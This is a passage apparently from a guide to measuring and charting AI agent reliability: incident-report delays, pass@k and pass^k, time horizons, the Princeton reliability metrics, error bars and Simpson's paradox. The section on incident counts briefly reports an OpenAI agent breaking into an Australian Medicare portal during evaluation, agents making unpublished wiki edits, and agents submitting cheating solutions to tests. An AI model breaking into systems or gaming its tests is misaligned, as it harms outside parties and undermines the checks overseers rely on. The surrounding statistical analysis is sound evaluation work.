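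Both studies also split the results by type of task. Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, a bigger gap than the usual one between agents on the same type of task. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found significant differences between agents in only 6 of 64 tests, all on bug fixes or new features. Claude Code had the highest rate for documentation, at 92.3%, but on only 13 requests. A leaderboard that ranks agents by one overall merge rate doesn't show the effect of task type, the small samples, or how few of the differences between agents are significant.

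### What incident counts measure

An incident appears on a public list only if it happens, someone notices it and someone publishes it. A change at any of these stages changes the count.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. According to Forlini, the earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most were from May or June. OpenAI added four that week, all from June, and had not learned of three of them until August or September. It had launched its voluntary reporting scheme a month earlier with six cases, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A chart by publication date would show the total more than tripling in a month, mostly because of incidents already several months old.

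The breach of an Australian government website shows how long the delays can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a portal for Medicare statistics | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
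| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public announcement on 24 September. A dashboard could count the incident in June, August or September, depending on which date it uses. OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and without that review it might not have appeared in any month.

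These delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose that ten incidents happen every month, and that a company finds three in the month they happen, six by the end of the next month, eight by the end of the month after that and all ten a month later. (These numbers are invented.) A chart drawn at the end of October would show:

| Month of incident | Actual incidents | Incidents on the chart |
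|---|---|---|
| July | 10 | 10 |
| August | 10 | 8 |
| September | 10 | 6 |
| October | 10 | 3 |

The chart shows a steep improvement, but nothing has changed. If the company knows its usual delays, it can divide each month's count by the share of incidents it expects to have found so far, so October becomes 3 / 0.3 = 10. Epidemiologists make similar corrections to recent counts of disease. The estimate is rough, because finding two or four incidents by chance, instead of three, would have changed it to 7 or 13. It will also be wrong if detection speeds up or slows down, and it can't include incidents that nobody ever finds. Shading the recent months as incomplete is a simpler option.

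OpenAI's 19 cases are ambiguous in the same way. The small number from after June could reflect a real improvement, because OpenAI says it has blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation. It could also mean that OpenAI hasn't found or published the later cases yet. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its evaluation and reinforcement learning traffic, which should raise the number of cases it finds even if its agents behave no worse.

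Outsiders sometimes find what a company hasn't published. Fortune (2026) linked some of the agents' activity to Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page showed them requesting one news address tens of thousands of times. OpenAI already knew about the German wiki edits but, according to Engadget, had decided not to publish them because the case resembled ones it had already shared. That policy might be sensible for a list of lessons, but it makes the list unsuitable for counting failures, because the more often a problem recurs, the less likely each new case is to be included.

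Comparing companies by their incident counts is even less reliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split mostly reflects which company described its incidents in enough detail. The compilers also counted over 100 cheating solutions in their own tests but left out all except the most interesting. A fair comparison would need the number of runs at each company and a similar effort to find problems in them, and these lists provide neither.

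A company can make its own dashboard more informative by storing the date each incident happened, was found and was reported. The dashboard can then show how many runs the company monitored each month next to how many incidents it found in those runs.

### When the count is zero

A panel that reads "0 failures" is reassuring, but it means little without the number of runs. Suppose the refund agent goes through 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

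(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The upper end of a 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

300 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1% (the exact answer is 0.99%). For a reasonably large number of runs n, the bound is about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the agent's failure rate were 1%, it would make ten wrong refunds a week at 1,000 refunds a week, despite having no failures in testing. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

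The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the agent's real work. If the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 tasks, and the agent does the same thing on every attempt at a task, the shop has only 60 independent observations and the bound is about 5%. If the tests contain only simple refunds, the bound doesn't apply to disputed ones. It also doesn't apply if someone picks the longest streak without a failure from a year of results.

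The 1% limit also assumes that the grader would have caught any failure. The shop's grader catches only 40% of bad runs, so the 1% limit applies only to failures it detects. The limit on all failures is 1% / 0.4, or 2.5%. A more accurate panel would read "0 failures detected in 300 runs; true rate could be as high as 2.5%".

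## Summarising reliability in a score

The refund agent completed about 831 of its 1,000 tasks correctly, or 83%, if every unfinished run counts as a failure. Very different agents could have that average. Suppose the shop gives an agent the same task five times. If every task has an 83% chance of success, all five attempts succeed 39% of the time (0.83⁵). If the agent always succeeds on 83% of tasks and never on the other 17%, all five succeed 83% of the time. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can learn which requests it gets wrong and send those to staff.

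To find out which kind of agent it has, the shop must run each test task several times in a copy of its systems.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Here they are for the two possible refund agents:

| Measure | Every task succeeds 83% of the time | 83% of tasks always succeed, 17% never do |
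|---|---|---|
| Average success | 83% | 83% |
| pass@5 | 99.99% | 83% |
| pass^5 | 39% | 83% |

Increasing k can raise pass@k and lower pass^k, but never the reverse, so either score is close to meaningless when a dashboard shows it without k.

pass@k suits work where something reliable picks out a good attempt before anyone depends on it, such as a coding agent whose changes must pass a thorough set of tests. pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect. The first refund the agent issues is the one the customer gets, so it doesn't help her that one attempt in five would have been right.

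Even where pass@k suits the work, it assumes a perfect check. The shop's grader passes 99% of good runs and 60% of bad ones. If every task has an 83% chance of success and the harness retries until the grader is satisfied, the share of accepted runs that are correct is

(0.83 × 0.99) / (0.83 × 0.99 + 0.17 × 0.60) ≈ 89%

That is well short of the 99.99% in the table.

### Estimating them from a few runs

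Suppose a task has c successes in n runs. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The usual estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For each task, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one success. A benchmark then averages the result over its tasks.

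These estimates vary widely when there are few runs. Eight successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^8 of C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%. But if the true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, the true pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The table shows every estimate that ten runs can produce, and how often each would occur for such an agent.

| Successes in 10 runs | Estimated pass^8 | How often this happens |
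|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% |

The estimates average 16.8% when weighted by how often they occur, so the formula is right in the long run and works reasonably well across hundreds of tasks, but it's nearly useless for one task. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives a less erratic estimate, but it's too high on average (about 29% here) because lucky samples raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. Both methods are unreliable for a single task because eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, and therefore with a pass^8 from 0.3% to 63%.

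*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at PayPal for testing agents on simulated customers. It uses this example and presents the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. Apart from relying on a small sample, this confuses repeats of one task with a series of different users. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an average pass^8 of 80%, because repeating a task doesn't change the result. But if eight users bring different, randomly drawn tasks, they all succeed only if every task comes from that 80%, and the chance of that is 16.8% (0.8^8).

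When users arrive independently with random tasks, only the average success rate matters, and the chance that k of them all succeed is at most the average pass^k. The pass^k metric instead suits cases where many people send the same request, as would happen if the shop recalled a lamp and every buyer asked for a refund in the same week.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of 19 combinations of task and customer personality. When the task was to check whether a customer was eligible for a refund, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs (88% or 94%), depending on the personality. Its estimated pass^8 was only 0.23 with 14 successes and 0.50 with 15. Because one extra failure more than halves the score, a chart of pass^8 alone would make the personalities look much more different than 16 runs each can show.

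### Consistency on easy questions

Models that rarely fail on a single try can still be noticeably inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. In the November 2026 results, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On the matching pass@4 measure, all five scored 100%.

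The gap between the pass@4 and pass^4 scores ran from 7.6 points for the most consistent model to 80.1 points for the least. A leaderboard of pass@4 scores would hide nearly all of this difference in consistency.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also used single questions without tools, so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which should concern a shop that wants its agent to judge photographs of broken lamps but has little relevance to an agent that only reads orders.

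### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon summarises how well a model does on tasks of different lengths. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, popularised the measure. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

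*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and gave a horizon of around 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

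The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need for a task, and the model may finish much sooner. The model should fail about half of the tasks of that length, and it may also fail many shorter ones, so the figure doesn't mean that it can safely work alone for 27 hours. As an illustration, suppose the odds of success double whenever the task length halves. The model would then reach 80% success, or odds of 4 to 1, on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are usually more relevant to an operator, although an 80% success rate would still be too low for a shop's refunds.

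Like any average, the horizon also doesn't show whether the model fails the same half of the tasks every time or fails each task half the time.

Horizons also don't carry over well from one kind of work to another. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Horizons are also a poor guide to work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

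Equal increases in the time horizon also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

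The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A dashboard can reasonably use time horizons to show that models are improving quickly on software tasks, but its readers shouldn't use them to decide how long a refund agent can go without supervision.

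### The Princeton reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues built Princeton's AI Agent Reliability Tracker to measure reliability separately from success. They looked at how fields such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability, chose four dimensions and divided them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
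| Consistency | Mix of actions | The agent uses the same kinds of actions in the same proportions each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The agent acts in the same order each time |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls don't vary |
| Robustness | Faults | The success rate doesn't fall when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | The success rate doesn't fall when data formats or field names change |
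| Robustness | Prompts | The success rate doesn't fall when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks with a confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time, and so on |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Every success has a higher confidence rating than every failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | The agent is fully confident in every success and not at all in any failure |
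| Safety | Compliance | No run breaks a rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Any violations are harmless |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times, across 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the check for wrong answer keys. Further runs used reworded instructions, different data formats and simulated tool faults. The language model GPT-4o checked the traces for rule violations.

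The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, where action consistency combines the mix and order metrics. Predictability is the Brier score alone, calculated as one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The researchers report safety separately.

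The headline result is that reliability improved only slightly over about two years, while success rates rose steadily. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate metrics explain more:

- Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each attempt but varied the order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
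- Most models coped well with faults and changed formats. Rewording the instructions did more damage, especially on GAIA.
- Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed, and some of the most recent were worse.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

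The paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of agents' work, that it used one harness for each, that a language model judged safety, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics. It also notes that turning off random word choice may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on an earlier version of the study, adds that they fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments, so their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

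The good results on tool faults may be partly due to the test. The researchers set the fault rate at 20% of calls. But in the pseudocode they give, the software around the tool then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. If the real code works the same way, the agent sees a fault on only

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1%

of its calls. A refund agent whose payment service is down for an hour would face much worse.

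### A top score for an agent that usually fails

The metrics are designed to be independent of the success rate, which has an odd consequence. Two hypothetical agents illustrate it. Specialist always solves the same tenth of its tasks, always fails the rest, and correctly predicts which ones it will solve. Generalist has a 90% chance of success on every task and always reports 90% confidence. Both take the same steps at the same cost on every attempt, and disturbances don't affect either.

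| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency (expected, five runs) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Predictability | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Specialist gets the maximum robustness score of 1 because the score is its success rate under disturbance divided by its normal success rate, and both are 10%. A real agent's steps and costs would vary a little, but it could still score close to 1 while failing nine tasks in ten.

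This is partly reasonable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan use accuracy to mean how often an agent fails and reliability to mean how it fails, and Specialist's failures are easy to manage. The shop could let it handle the tenth of requests it can do and send the rest to staff, while Generalist would make unpredictable mistakes with customers' money. But a manager who sorts a table by overall reliability would pick Specialist without knowing that it leaves 90% of the work undone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy, "not instead of it", and their tracker shows both. Anyone who copies only the reliability score into a slide or a procurement table loses that safeguard.

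### How the number of runs changes a consistency score

A subtler problem is that outcome consistency can be too high when each task has only a few runs. The score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should therefore score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

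To see why, let p be the true chance of success and K the number of independent runs. The average of any squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. The average of 2p̂ − 1 is 2p − 1. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/K, and doubling p̂ multiplies its variance by four. The expected score is therefore

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For p = 0.5 and K = 5, this is 0 + 1/5 = 0.2. The second term comes only from having few runs. With three runs the coin-flip task scores 0.33 on average, and with one run it scores 1, because there is no other run to compare it with. A team that cut its testing from five runs to three to save money would raise its consistency score.

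The researchers used five runs for every model, so this affects their comparisons less than it would affect a comparison between two dashboards. It's also easy to correct. If C is the published score, then

(K × C − 1) / (K − 1)

equals the true value on average. A score of 0.50 from five runs becomes 0.375. Single tasks can get negative values this way, so the correction belongs on the average over many tasks.

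The metric isn't fully independent of the success rate either. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task and improves from 10% to 50%, its expected outcome consistency with five runs falls from 0.71 to 0.20. The score was higher before because the agent failed nearly every time, which counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues use this effect to explain why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, and it might also partly explain why smaller models scored well. A chart of consistency over time therefore needs the success rate next to it.

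Scores can also change because the formula changes. In March 2026, the formula for outcome consistency on the tracker's *Methodology* page gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as three in five. Under the formula in the published paper, four in five scores 0.36 and three in five scores 0.04. Four readers spotted a mistake in an earlier version of the calculation, according to the paper. Correcting it was right, but anyone who added new scores to a chart of old ones would see consistency improve even if the agents had not changed. A version number beside the score would prevent this confusion.

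### How fixing minor violations can worsen a severity score

The harm-severity metric covers only runs that broke a rule. Each of these runs gets a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is one minus the average weight.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 runs, nine times in a minor way and once severely. Engineers then fix the nine minor problems.

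| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Average weight of violations | 0.325 | 1 |
| Harm severity score | 0.675 | 0 |
| Combined safety score | 0.968 | 0.990 |

The agent has clearly improved, but its harm-severity score has dropped from 0.675 to 0, the lowest possible value. The score covers only violating runs, so that a large number of clean runs can't hide how bad the violations are. The zero makes sense when read together with compliance, because violations are now rare and the one that remains is severe. Shown in its own panel with a red arrow, the zero would suggest that the fix had backfired.

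The combined safety score does move in the right direction. It multiplies the share of runs with a violation by the average weight of those violations and subtracts the result from one. But an agent with four minor violations in 100 runs scores 0.990, the same as an agent with one severe violation, because the weights treat the two as equal. Few shops would consider sending a customer's card details to a stranger only as bad as giving four slightly wrong explanations of the refund policy.

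The severity labels are also inconsistent. The instructions to GPT-4o describe a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example. The metric then counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as "medium", with half the maximum weight, and only scores above 8 as "high". A manager who read "no high-severity violations" on a panel built this way might not realise that an agent had exposed personal data.

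Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that no gain elsewhere can offset a decline in it. They acknowledge that leaving safety out makes the overall score an incomplete measure of reliability.

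### Choosing and publishing weights

Equal weights are a decision about what matters, even though they can look neutral. In the Princeton score, outcome consistency is a third of consistency, which is a third of the total, so it counts for one ninth, while the Brier score counts for a third. An agent whose outcome consistency fell from 1 to 0.2 would lose only about 0.09 overall. Yet this is the metric a customer would notice most, because it measures whether the same request gets the same result.

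A component's influence also depends on how much it varies between agents. If nearly every agent scores close to 1 for faults and changed formats, those metrics raise every total by about the same amount and hardly affect the ranking. The Brier score has a narrower useful range than its 0 to 1 scale suggests, because an agent that always reports 50% confidence gets 0.75 whether or not its answers are correct. Because these high scores raise the total, an overall score of 0.8 can be less impressive than it sounds.

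The paper uses equal weights only as a default, and recommends looking at the individual metrics that matter for an application and dropping the rest. For example, an agent that takes the same steps every time is easier to audit, but one that finds another way round an obstacle may be more useful. Choosing metrics by application is sensible, but it means that two dashboards can show a "reliability score" built from different metrics. A dashboard that uses a composite score should therefore show its components and weights beside it, along with the success rate.

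It should also show whether the ranking survives other reasonable weights. Here are two more invented agents:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Predictability | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Overall, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Overall, consistency counts for half | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Alder leads with equal weights. If the other two dimensions share the remaining weight equally, Birch overtakes it once consistency counts for more than 37.5% of the score, only slightly above the equal weight of a third. Nobody should choose between these agents based on a two-point lead. As with exclusion rules, the shop should decide how much it cares about consistency before it sees the scores. If one agent is ahead on every component, the weights don't affect which agent leads, and the dashboard can show this.

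A dashboard should list severe failures on their own line, outside any average, with the number of runs examined and a short description of each case. If the refund agent sends one customer's address to another, the panel should show "1 severe failure in 900 runs: disclosed a customer's address", with a link to the trace. A release rule can then use that line, for example by blocking any new version that adds a severe failure in testing. If the line shows zero after 900 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still about one in 300, by the rule of three.

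## Charting comparisons and changes over time

Most decisions about an agent depend on a comparison, such as this week against last week or a new version against the old one. The refund agent's grader passed 864 of 900 finished runs (96.0%) in the first week. Suppose it passes 843 of 900 (93.7%) in the next, another invented figure. A line chart will show a drop, but it would show some movement between almost any two weeks, because chance affects which requests arrive and how the agent handles them.

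### Is the drop more than noise?

The standard error measures how far a result typically lands from its long-run average by chance. For a pass rate p from n independent runs, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the result:

| | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 96.0% | 0.65 points | 94.7% to 97.3% |
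| Week 2 | 93.7% | 0.81 points | 92.1% to 95.3% |

The two intervals overlap, and many readers would conclude that the drop could be noise. That's a mistake, because the question is about the difference, which has its own standard error:

√(0.65² + 0.81²) ≈ 1.04 points

The drop is therefore 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.4. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. *Overlap but Significant* shows that, in general, when two results have equal standard errors, a gap of 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92. A dashboard can avoid the problem by showing an interval for the change itself.

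By the same arithmetic, the shop would need about 6,700 runs in each week to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 95% on a weekly chart. With 900 runs a week, "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed. Jarmak recommends reporting the smallest difference a comparison could have detected, so that readers don't take false reassurance from a weak test.

The formula is also unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. If the agent passes 29 of 30 runs, the formula gives an interval of 90% to 103%, and if the agent passes all 30, the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a more sensible 83% to 99% for 29 of 30.

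Dashboards make many comparisons at once, which creates false alarms. If nothing has changed and 20 independent panels each test for a change at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant result. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for this across every pair of models, including pairs a user might not have reported.

### Repeated runs of the same task

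Suppose the shop tests its agent on 60 tasks, five times each, and 240 of the 300 runs succeed:

| Successes in five runs | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 |

With n = 300, the usual formula gives an interval of 75.5% to 84.5% around the estimate of 80%. But as in the zero-failure example, repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as the runs of one task, a cluster.

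When every task has the same number of runs, the fix is to treat each task's success rate as a single observation. The 60 rates have a standard deviation of 0.337, so the standard error is 0.337 / √60, or 4.4 points, and the interval is 71.5% to 88.5%. This is nearly twice as wide as the interval calculated by treating all 300 runs as independent. The 300 runs contain about as much information as 84 independent runs would.

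The correction can be large on real benchmarks too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models. The clustered standard error was three times the usual one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, clustering widened intervals by 11% to 27% but left the ranking of models the same in all 10,000 resamples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a "95%" interval covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

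In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, a second run per task cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks are in the test. After a few runs per task, the shop should spend its budget on new tasks.

Turning off random word choice to narrow the error bars can widen them instead. In another of Miller's examples, every task with a better than even chance of success becomes a certain success, and every other task becomes a certain failure. The variation between tasks triples, and repeating the tasks more times can't reduce it. The results also describe a different agent from the one the shop uses, unless the live agent has the same setting.

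### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the best comparison is task by task. Suppose the shop tests its current agent and a candidate replacement once each on 200 tasks:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent passes | 158 | 6 |
| Current agent fails | 18 | 18 |

The current agent passes 82% of the tasks and the candidate 88%. Both agents ran the same tasks and got the same result on 176 of them, so those 176 don't show which agent is better. The interval for the six-point difference, based on the differences within each task, is 1.3 to 10.7 points, which excludes zero. If the agents had worked on separate sets of tasks, the interval would be −1 to 13 points, and the shop couldn't rule out chance.

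McNemar's test, a standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 24 tasks where the agents disagreed. If the agents were equally good, each would win about 12 of these, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen about 2% of the time. An engineer should also read the six tasks that only the current agent passed, since a six-point gain could come with a serious new fault.

Pairing doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because it led by 0.300 on one task. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. The lead on that task, which came from one unusually low score in the original run, had disappeared. Jarmak also cites a study of 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which the score from a single pass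 through a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, more than many published improvements.

The two agents also need the same starting conditions. Jarmak had to discard one of her own designs because one configuration received a modified copy of the code while the other received the original. The refund shop would need to restore its order database before each attempt. Live requests can't be paired this way because each one normally goes to only one agent.

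### What an error bar can stand for

The same 60-task test can produce very different bars around the 80%:

| What the bar shows | Range |
|---|---|
| One standard error, with tasks as clusters | 75.6% to 84.4% |
| 95% interval, with tasks as clusters | 71.5% to 88.5% |
| 95% interval, wrongly treating all 300 runs as independent | 75.5% to 84.5% |
| One standard deviation of the tasks' success rates | 46% to 100%, cut off at the top |

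Rabanser and colleagues state that the error bars in the Princeton charts show one standard error. Such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. If two of these bars just touch, chance alone would produce a gap that large between two equally good agents about 16% of the time, assuming independent results. For two 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is 0.6%.

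Unlabelled error bars are common. Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post by the researcher Ian Arawjo, notes that Scale AI's leaderboard calls its bars only a "range" and that an Anthropic chart names the method used to compute its bars but not what they represent. Arawjo found only one organisation, METR, that used clearly labelled 95% intervals, and its bars were so faint that they were hard to see. The journal *Nature Methods* also rarely used 95% intervals. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of the journal in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and only one bar showed a 95% interval.

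### How people misread intervals and bars

Intervals can mislead even when they are correct and labelled. Hofman and colleagues told online participants that they were about to compete in a boulder-sliding contest for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars", and asked how much they would pay to rent a better boulder. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the better one 104. Single slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the better boulder would win only 57% of the time. That makes it worth about 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cares only about average winnings.

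Half the charts showed 95% confidence intervals for the average, which were narrow and clearly separate. The others showed 95% prediction intervals, the range where most single slides would land, which were wide and almost completely overlapped. Of 2,351 participants, 1,743 passed an attention check. Those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more and overestimated the better boulder's chance of winning. In a second experiment, putting the confidence intervals on a wider axis helped somewhat, but prediction intervals and animated samples of single slides worked better. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that people also overestimated effects when they saw only the difference between two averages, and that adding confidence intervals could make this worse.

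The confidence intervals were correct, but they described averages. A manager responsible for thousands of refunds needs the average, while the contestants were betting on a single slide and needed the spread of individual outcomes. Problems arise when a dashboard shows one of these and the reader needs the other. For cost or time per run, the shop should show the spread of single runs as well as the average. For pass rates, it can describe how much the difference would matter to individual customers. If one run were picked at random from each of the two weeks, both would pass or both would fail about 90% of the time, even though the drop between the weeks is statistically significant.

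Bar charts can also mislead viewers about uncertainty, even with error bars. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) ran crowdsourced experiments and found that bar charts with error bars didn't convey uncertainty accurately or consistently. As Arawjo summarises their argument, viewers treat values inside the bar as likelier than values the same distance above it, and they treat the end of an error bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. On a bar drawn up to 96%, a true rate of 95% would look more plausible than 97%. Viewers did better with violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is, and with gradient plots, which fade out towards unlikely values. Arawjo proposes a version for AI results that is solid across the 95% interval and fades through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. A plain dot with a labelled interval would at least remove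 the filled area that causes the first bias.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Here are two more invented weeks, in which a perfect grader checks all 1,000 tasks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 760 of 800 (95%) | 893 of 950 (94%) |
| Hard tasks | 100 of 200 (50%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All tasks | 860 of 1,000 (86.0%) | 916 of 1,000 (91.6%) |

The agent did worse on both kinds of task, but the headline figure rose by 5.6 points because hard tasks fell from 20% of the work to 5%. This change is a mix shift, and statisticians call the reversal it causes Simpson's paradox.

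A significance test on the headline figure won't detect the problem. The interval for the rise is 2.8 to 8.4 points, so the rise is much too large to be due to chance, but it has nothing to do with the agent improving.

One remedy is to draw a separate line for each type of task, with the number of tasks beside it. Another is to calculate every week's average with the same fixed mix. With week 1's mix of 80% easy and 20% hard tasks, week 2 would have scored

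0.80 × 94% + 0.20 × 46% = 84.4%

which is 1.6 points lower than week 1. The size of the drop depends on the chosen mix. It would be about 1.2 points with week 2's mix and 2.5 points with equal shares, so the dashboard should state which mix it uses. If one group had improved and the other had got worse, even the direction could depend on this choice.

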